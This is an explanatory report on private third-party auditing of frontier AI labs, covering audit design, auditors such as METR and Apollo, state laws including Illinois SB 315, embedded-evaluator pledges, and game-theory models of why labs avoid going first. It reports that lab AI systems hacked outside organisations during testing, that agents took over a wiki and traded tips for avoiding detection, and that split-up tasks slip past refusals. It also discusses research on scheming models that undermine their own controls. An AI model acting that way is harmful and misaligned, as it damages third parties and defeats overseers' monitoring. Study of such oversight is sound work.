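# Private third-party auditing of frontier AI labs: institutional design and why no lab wants to go first

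## What is an outside audit of an AI lab?

A third-party audit of an AI lab is a check, by a body outside the company, of whether the lab's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices are good enough. The auditor uses non-public evidence and judges its findings against a stated standard. The audit is private when the auditor is not a government agency. Accountants already examine the books of public companies, and independent laboratories test electrical goods, but this kind of outside check is new in AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that full audits did not yet exist, though they counted at least one recent review as an early, limited example.

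### Labs, tests and certificates

A lab, or frontier developer, is a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues include companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best available. Each large lab has a safety framework, a set of published rules for identifying, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. For example, a rule might require stronger safeguards once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

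An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a corporate network or whether it misleads its user when that would help it finish a task. Most of the work outsiders did on labs' models up to the end of 2025 was evaluation, and most of these outsiders had no more access than an ordinary user. An audit ends in a judgement about the lab, which test scores alone can't provide. Its evidence can include evaluations, server logs, internal memos and interviews.

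Certification is narrower than auditing. A certifier declares whether a product or an organisation meets a standard, usually with a yes or no, and often grants a mark that the seller can display. An audit may end in a certificate or in a long list of qualifications. For AI, the qualified report could well be more accurate, since a lab can change a model's filters or give it new tools the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding.

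People use all of these terms loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, found that proposals for "third-party assessment" had little in common. Some were for audits of particular uses of AI. Others were for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that can certify models and that, in some schemes, a public authority licenses. Others were for one central testing body, a government office that approves models before release, or outsiders who work inside the labs.

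It also matters who does the checking. A lab that checks itself knows where everything is and has strong reasons to like the answer; Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. A customer, such as a bank that tests a model before buying it, has better incentives. But the bank sees only the product, and the next bank has to do the work again. A third party can do the work once for everybody, and it has no launch date to meet. Its trouble is that it starts outside the door and learns what the lab lets it learn. (There are awkward cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, and a rival is certainly an outsider, though hardly a disinterested one.)

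### Three parties, and what a finding contains

Every audit involves a lab, an auditor and the people who rely on the result, including business customers, insurers, investors, legislators, and members of the public who never chose to use the technology. The auditor is there because these people need an assessment of the lab that they cannot make themselves, yet they usually have no say in how the audit is set up. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) complained that safety claims about AI still rest on the labs' own evaluations or on vendors the labs select. The contracts also tend to be confidential, so a reader of the final report may not know what the auditor agreed not to examine.

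An outside audit should give its reader a finding with four parts: a claim, a standard, evidence and an opinion. For example, a lab might claim that criminals cannot steal its model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the safeguards the lab adds to its public product.

That statement is the claim, but nobody could audit it as worded, because "cannot" allows no exceptions and "criminals" covers both a bored teenager and a professional ransomware gang. The standard has to make both terms precise. It might require that an organised group with no state backing, given six months and one bribed employee, would fail to copy the weights of any of the lab's most capable models. The auditor then knows what evidence to collect: a list of every place the weights are stored, logs of who opened them, interviews with the engineers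 who control access, and a penetration test, in which hired attackers try to break in. The opinion is the auditor's judgement of whether this evidence meets the standard, how sure the auditor is, and what the judgement doesn't cover. An honest opinion might be that the protections met the standard from March to June on the systems the auditor examined, but that the auditor never saw the copy of the weights that a large customer keeps in its own data centre.

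A penetration test or model evaluation produces evidence. It becomes an audit only when someone compares that evidence with a standard and signs a judgement.

The type of audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. If a lab's safety framework requires two employees to approve any copying of model weights, a compliance audit checks whether two employees approved each copy, while an adequacy assessment examines whether requiring two approvals would prevent theft. A lab could pass the compliance audit with a perfect record and still have its weights stolen because the rule was too weak.

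Audit opinions also differ in how much readers can rely on them. A few weeks spent reviewing documents the lab supplied may turn up honest mistakes but will probably not catch a lab that set out to deceive. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence a finding deserves. They draw on a lesson from accounting, where the public tends to believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less.

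### Why the audit covers the company

An audit of only one model at the moment of release can miss the risk of theft elsewhere in the lab, though it would be simpler. An auditor could examine the lab's public service, find sound login checks and good monitoring for abuse, and truthfully report that the service is well defended, while the weights sit on a research cluster with much weaker protection. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat a finding about one part of a company as true of the whole. They write that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two labs, and they suspect further cases that never became public.

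A lab runs many models at once, including research versions, partner previews and internal tools with wider permissions than its commercial products, so an auditor who examines only the flagship model learns little about the rest. A model that seems safe when tested alone can also be unsafe as part of a larger system. For example, it may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but carry it out when other software splits the task into steps and submits them one at a time.

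Labs also use their own models inside the company, often before release or without any release, which is called internal deployment. In the summer of 2026, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked into other organisations' computers during testing, as Taylor (2026) recounts in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. One of the victims was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, argued in September that tests of the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. It is not a neutral judge of this proposal, since it would be an obvious candidate for the job, but its point about timing seems hard to dispute, because testing a finished model comes too late to prevent harm done during development.

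Auditing the company also means examining its computer use and its decisions. Records of computing power can reveal a large training run that nobody announced. If the lab cannot account for its own machines, either it has lost track of what it is doing or it is hiding something. To examine decisions, the auditor can ask who has the power to stop a release, what happened the last time somebody objected, and what deadline the risk report had to meet. The auditor can use the answers to judge how far to trust the rest of the evidence.

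All this costs more than testing a model, and an auditor who tries to examine everything may not examine anything well. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit can keep to one area, provided its conclusions explain how that area relates to the rest of the company. That seems reasonable, but an audit can be too narrow. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, and according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, its scope appears to have been too small to change what employers did.

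### Who does the work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether labs are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It runs evaluations, investigates incidents and publishes assessments. It accepts no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free model access that they provide. In an earlier notice, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. Its work has since moved closer to auditing. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at METR, count its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first limited audits. Four labs have since let it test internal models and review non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary.

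Apollo Research was more willing to use the word "audit". In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, it announced that it aimed to serve as an external auditor of both AI systems and the processes that produce them. It specialises in studying scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from the people in charge of it, and it says it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) also said that a separate team would build products for monitoring AI agents.

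The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes audits and leaves others to perform them. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, announced it on 15 January 2026, with $7.5 million raised toward a goal of $13 million, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote, "We're not trying to be the auditors exactly," but he also mentioned plans for pilot audits with companies. AVERI's definition of "frontier AI auditing" has become a common reference point. It covers verifying what labs claim about safety and security, and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities must be rigorous and draw on "deep, secure access to non-public information", so even a well-designed benchmark run on a public chatbot does not qualify.

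Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have examined models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that labs then fixed. But this testing covers much less than an audit. The framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 is voluntary and concerns models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Tests under it would not show how a lab guards its weights or decides to release a model. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

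Brundage and colleagues propose that private bodies do the auditing, while governments set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors. They argue that government agencies struggle to hire experts and keep pace with the technology, and that leaving most audits to private bodies keeps power over AI from collecting in one place. Events in Washington have since lent some support to the worry about concentrated power. The American testing body, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This is a fair argument against relying on one agency,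 but it doesn't show that private auditors would be more willing to resist pressure.

### Four design problems

The first question about an outside audit is whether the auditor is independent, because the lab decides which auditors get access. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

An auditor's need for access can conflict with its need for independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Working inside the lab would give them that access, but auditors who work there start to make friends with the staff. The law professor Lilian Edwards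 called that arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Krywko found in September 2026 that there was no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of an AI lab. Until there is one, two honest auditors could examine the same lab and reach opposite opinions, and a lab that can choose between them will prefer the one with the more favourable opinion. Publishing every detail of the test would not solve this, since a lab could then prepare for the test while neglecting the risk.

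The last issue is participation, because the lab that most needs an audit may decline one. Brundage and colleagues point out that audits will always cost something, so if only some labs take part, the careful ones bear the expense while the public stays exposed to the worst labs.

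## Have the labs resisted outside audits?

Until 2026, most labs resisted mandatory audits far more than voluntary outside scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic have let outsiders test their models since 2023, but the industry was much less willing to let anyone else decide when checks happened, what they covered and who read the results. Audit clauses disappeared from bills in California and New York. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic backed an Illinois law that makes audits compulsory, and Anthropic promised outside evaluators more access than the law requires, so hostility to oversight can't fully explain the labs' record.

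### Voluntary testing, 2023 to 2025

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave ARC Evals (later METR) early access to test the model for dangerous capabilities. ARC Evals did the same work on Anthropic's Claude and Claude 2. According to *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), it concluded each time that the version it had tested did not have dangerous capabilities. The paper notes that it was unclear what a lab should do if a future test found them.

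No law required these tests, and the first commitments governments obtained were loose. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Neither set of commitments specified who should do the testing, how much the tester should see or what should follow a bad result, so a lab could comply by giving a few outsiders a week with a nearly finished model.

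Even by that standard, the labs' performance was uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR and the British and American government testers early access to several of their main models. But OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, launched Grok 4 that July with no report. Meta and Microsoft published safety frameworks by the February 2025 deadline that the Seoul signatories had accepted. Without a safety report, the public can't tell whether outsiders tested a model.

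Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, argued in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that promises are not enough because companies have an "extremely strong incentive" to take shortcuts on their own safety plans. He said government should therefore set a minimum that applies to everyone.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The companies' opposition is weak evidence that they resist audits in particular, because the audit requirement was one part of a large bill and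 much of the opposition concerned other parts, such as developers' liability for harm.

### How two states dropped their audit clauses

After the veto, California's working group on AI policy recommended third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. According to the San Francisco Public Press, late amendments to the state's next bill, SB 53, removed such audits, sharply cut the fines and narrowed whistleblower protections after industry lobbyists complained that early drafts contained too many constraints. The version that became law in 2025 relies on labs to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents.

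The next attempt was New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which as introduced would have made large developers hire third-party auditors to verify their compliance. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul continued until December. City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul opened them with a text nearly identical to SB 53. SB 53 no longer had an audit clause, so copying it would leave audits out of New York's law too, without anyone having to argue against them in Albany.

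Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cites a person familiar with the talks, who said the draft also dropped many other measures, including detailed safety standards, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and a duty to report security incidents. Legislators negotiated some measures back in, and the final law was slightly stronger than California's.

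Sources disagree about what happened to the audit clause in New York's RAISE Act. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says that New York first passed an audit requirement, then dropped it during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. MultiState reports only that the bill had the requirement when introduced and that the final law does not, so it may have been removed before the legislature passed the bill. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, published by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in December 2025, still listed an annual audit among the act's requirements. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) says that New York requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply.

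The final law probably requires no audit. In July 2026, another law firm, Crowell & Moring, compared the three states' laws in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* and found an audit requirement only in Illinois. That comparison was made seven months after the signing, so it should be more reliable than a summary written around the time of the signing. But it is unclear when the audit clause was removed, so it would be rash to say that Hochul deleted it because the labs asked.

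The people who had worked to weaken California's law turned to lobbying in New York and set up Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was an early donor in a personal capacity. Tech:NYC, the local industry group, sought smaller changes. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that the group preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's rewrite went further than the group had sought. Labour groups, startups, investors and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill.

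Anthropic says it supports both laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that in 2025 the company wanted labs to disclose their safety procedures, tests and incidents. He had feared that more detailed rules, written before anyone knew what form the risks would take, would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. So even the lab most supportive of regulation was campaigning that year for disclosure rather than compulsory audits.

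### The Illinois fight over SB 315

Illinois kept the audit clause in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires the largest labs to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits. Only five senators voted against the bill, and the House passed it unanimously.

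NetChoice (2026) argued against the clause in testimony to a House committee in May. The bill required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and NetChoice pointed out that the safety of frontier models had no such standards, no agreed auditing method and no scheme for licensing auditors. A lab that could not find a suitable auditor would still risk penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice also complained that the bill's terms were too vague to audit. The bill forbade labs to release a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and NetChoice asked whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would count as reasonable, or 0.01%. NetChoice wanted the legislature to delete the clause, or at least to wait for a study of whether qualified auditors existed.

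NetChoice was right that the standards were still missing that autumn, but its remedy of waiting for an auditing profession to appear is harder to defend. Few people will write standards or train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy, so a legislature could wait a long time. The NYU Stern centre made a similar argument and added that everyone had until 2028 to prepare.

The centre also noted that SB 315 requires only a compliance audit. That weakens the complaint about vague terms, because the auditor doesn't have to decide how much catastrophic risk is reasonable. But a lab's own framework can be vague too. The centre quotes "we may also solicit external expert input" as an example of the promises labs make, and no auditor could show that a lab had broken it. NetChoice's warning about the burden on startups seems misplaced, since the audits apply only to developers with more than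 $500 million in annual revenue.

Some objections did change the bill. A state senator, Curran, complained in committee that nothing in it would stop a next-door neighbour from acting as the auditor. Amendments then clarified who could audit, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, and moved the start from 2027 to 2028. According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, and Anthropic shaped these amendments. Anthropic therefore helped to negotiate the terms of its own future audits while it supported the bill, which is normal for a company facing regulation.

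OpenAI's support was more surprising because the company had earlier backed an Illinois bill that would have let labs escape liability for catastrophic harm, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later called that blanket support an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield.

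OpenAI said it backed SB 315 mainly because it wanted uniform rules, though it would have preferred a federal law. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction if their laws were aligned. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. On the day the House passed the bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws. If OpenAI has already decided to follow these rules, it has good reason to want its rivals to follow them too.

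### Amodei's pledge

In September 2026, after a bad summer for the industry, Anthropic went well beyond SB 315. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, and researchers then found that the company had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for avoiding detection. Then an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning publicly that OpenAI and Anthropic were gambling with people's lives, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

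A few days later, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on labs to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Under the plan, every lab would first admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

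The evaluators come first because agreements to slow down depend on them. Each lab will want to know whether its rivals are really slowing down, and Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying this. They would report incidents, examine the training process as well as finished models, and check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

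Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally. It promised evaluators permanent access, equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and the right to publish their findings without its editorial control. Amodei also called on governments to require other labs to match the commitment.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Within a week, an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), cited statements supporting the idea from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but none from Meta. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the letter, which asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the lab and accept no payment that depends on what they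 find.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see

The heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have endorsed embedding evaluators in labs, but their statements don't specify what an evaluator could see inside their companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and published terms for embedding evaluators.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explained that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can study this material in private and then publish a reasoned conclusion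 about the risk.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed in its redaction summary that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The arrangement let METR share its main conclusions freely and tell readers that redactions had been made. Anthropic left the conclusions alone, as it had promised, but readers lost much of what they would need to check them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such information might be dangerous to spread, but a company would also want to keep it from its competitors.

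OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors on 22 September. It wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity, and to test whether its safeguards hold up against attack. The principles gave labs time to fix problems before an assessor published its findings, and let labs request redactions, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

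The pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with its own subject and terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

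Critics thought this fell far short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI approves in advance the employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which might well deter employees from reporting problems.

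OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn about the restrictions. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI was running it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a weaker pledge that several labs had signed, and had not mentioned Altman's.

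### Refusing, bargaining and going first

The labs' attitudes to outside audits vary. Outright refusal is the rarest, at least in public, and has usually been directed at a law. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill contained much besides audits. By 2026 the open opposition came mainly from trade groups. Google and Meta have both been members of NetChoice, whose testimony on SB 315 included a note that its views were not necessarily those of its members. A company can oppose an audit clause through a trade group without putting its own name to the objection, but membership doesn't prove that Google or Meta did so here.

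From 2023 to 2025, the labs that admitted outsiders usually accepted checks only on their own terms. The lab chose the tester, the model and the dates, and it could decline next time. OpenAI's pilot still fits this description, with its approved list of employees and fixed end dates. Anthropic gives METR much broader access, but it also keeps some control because it can redact the evidence.

Other offers depend on rivals having to do the same. OpenAI's support for SB 315 was partly such an offer. In September 2026 it also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require labs to admit embedded evaluators (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Musk suggested that the leading American labs and three or four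 Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Amodei's essay of June 2026 also asked for compulsory third-party testing of every model above a certain level of computing power.

It is hard to know how sincere such offers are. A lab may agree to audits only if every lab must have them because it wants fair competition, or because it expects that no such requirement will pass. A lab that asks for one federal law may also be asking for an end to stricter state laws. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill to be stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. A lab gives better evidence of sincerity when it supports a specific bill that then passes and binds it, as both OpenAI and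 Anthropic did in Illinois.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab going first, but only since September 2026. The tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 were early examples on a much smaller scale. Amodei thinks a lab can gain from moving early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is the company's own account of its influence, and the events of that autumn only partly support it. Altman matched Anthropic's announcement the same day, but two months later OpenAI's assessors still could not read OpenAI's Slack.

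## Why is it costly for one lab to be audited alone?

A lab that accepts an outside audit pays almost all of the cost but keeps only part of the benefit, since its rivals also gain when the public trusts AI more or when one fewer lab has an accident. If its rivals refuse audits, the lab may also bear a first-mover cost by falling behind them and looking worse than they do. Five labs could therefore all refuse audits even if each would prefer that all five were audited. A well-known result in economics suggests the opposite, that a safe lab should be eager to prove it is safe. That incentive depends largely on whether customers and investors hold a refusal against a lab.

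### What the audited lab pays for

No one seems to have published figures for what an outside audit costs an AI lab, so we can only guess at the size of the costs, though their causes are fairly clear.

The largest disadvantage is probably delay. If an auditor has to finish before a release, the new model sits idle while competitors sign up customers. The auditor also needs time from the people the lab can least spare, such as the engineers who run the training cluster.

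An audit could also leak a lab's secrets. An auditor who understands how a lab protects its weights has a good idea of how to steal them, and one who reads the training plans learns things a rival would pay for. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers under carefully controlled terms. Such terms should make leaks less likely, but an AI auditor might need to understand how a lab makes its best product, which a financial auditor does not.

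An audit can also hurt a lab in court. Suppose an auditor reports that a lab guards its weights badly, and thieves later copy them. Anyone the thieves then harm can use the report to argue that the lab knew about the problem. A rival with equally bad protection but no report can claim it didn't know, though a court might still blame it for never checking. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes the same incentive to avoid finding out in medicine, where a drug company might study side effects less if it had to disclose everything it found.

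An audited lab may also have to publish bad news that its rivals can keep private. If all five leading labs shared a fault, only the audited lab would have a report about it, and the press would treat an industry-wide weakness as that lab's failure. The lab could truthfully reply that nobody has looked at the others, but that would sound like a weak defense.

In return, the lab learns about its faults before an attacker does. A bank choosing between two similar models may prefer the audited one, and some recruits may prefer to work at an audited lab. The lab's rivals don't get these benefits.

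Other benefits of an audit go to rivals and the public. A serious accident at one lab could bring harsh rules for every lab, so an audit that prevents the accident protects rivals too. Companies can also benefit from an industry's good reputation without helping to earn it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that some of the benefit goes to people outside the market. Bad brakes injure pedestrians as well as drivers, but a car maker that fixes them can't charge pedestrians for the added safety. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expected AI companies to underinvest in safety partly for this reason.

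### A game with five labs

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, five labs can each accept or refuse an audit. An audit costs the lab 4, gives it a private benefit of 2, and gives every lab, including the audited one, a shared benefit of 1. The audited lab also bears a first-mover cost equal to 3 times the share of its rivals that are unaudited, which ranges from 3 if all four refuse to 0 if all four accept.

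A lab that accepts alone gains 2 + 1 and loses 4 + 3, so its payoff changes by −4. If all four rivals have already accepted, the first-mover cost disappears, but the lab still loses 4 and gains 3, so accepting changes its payoff by −1. (It also gets 4 units of shared benefit from its rivals' audits, whether or not it accepts.) In general, if k rivals accept, accepting changes the lab's payoff by −4 + 0.75k, which is negative for every possible k. So each lab refuses and ends up with 0, though each would have had 3 (2 + 5 − 4) if all five had accepted.

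This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. The first-mover cost makes the dilemma worse but doesn't create it. Without that cost, a lab audited alone would still lose 1 unit, because it pays for the whole audit but keeps only 3 of the 7 units of benefit.

If the private benefit rises from 2 to 4, perhaps because large customers have started to prefer audited suppliers, a lab audited alone loses 2. With one audited rival it loses 1.25, and with two it loses 0.5, but with three it gains 0.25. Having no labs audited and having all of them audited are therefore both stable, because in either case no lab gains by changing its own choice. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a Stag Hunt, because each player is willing to cooperate if sufficiently assured that the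 others will.

In the assurance game, a lab that thinks each rival will accept an audit with probability p expects to gain 3p − 2 by accepting, so accepting is worthwhile only if p is above two thirds. A believable promise from rivals can therefore be enough to make it accept. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the expected gain is 3p − 4, which is negative even if rivals are certain to accept. Such a promise would then raise the total payoff from refusing, because the lab would share the benefit of its rivals' audits without being audited itself.

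The alternative is to penalise every lab that refuses an audit, such as through a fine, a lost contract or a higher insurance premium. With the private benefit back at 2, any penalty above 1 makes "all" stable, because a lab that drops out loses more than it saves. But "none" also remains stable until the penalty passes 4, after which a lab does better by accepting an audit, whatever its rivals do.

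The table gives the change in a lab's payoff if it accepts an audit.

| Rivals that accept | No penalty | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 3.5 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −2 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 1 | −3.25 | −1.25 | +0.25 | +1.75 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +2.5 |
| 3 | −1.75 | +0.25 | +1.75 | +3.25 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | +2.5 | +4 |

A penalty of 2 changes the labs' decisions exactly as the extra private benefit of 2 did. With a penalty of 3.5, a lab that accepts alone loses only 0.5, and once it has accepted, each of the others gains by following. A moderate penalty plus one willing lab can therefore have the same effect as a large penalty. This is perhaps the best argument for a unilateral step like Anthropic's pledge of September 2026, but such a step works only if rivals already face a penalty for refusing. With no penalty, the willing lab loses 4 and nobody follows.

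Some penalties for withholding information can also reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller disclosed less often when the damages or the chance of being caught increased, presumably because buyers who expect compensation worry less about the seller's silence and pay more for the asset. A penalty for refusing an audit should avoid this problem if everyone can see the refusal and the money doesn't go to the lab's customers.

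### What a race adds

Being audited first is a large disadvantage only if a lab loses a lot by being slower than its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the extreme case, a race to build the first very powerful AI.

In their model, n teams compete. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

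When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, a team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

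With five teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the teams mind each other's success half as much, the chance falls to 20%. With full enmity but only two teams, it is zero.

An audit that delays only one lab acts like an increase in that lab's level of care, s, while every other lab's stays the same. It makes the lab more careful but also makes a less careful competitor more likely to win, so even a lab that cares only about safety could have a reason to refuse. If every lab accepts the same delay, their order in the race doesn't change and this reason disappears.

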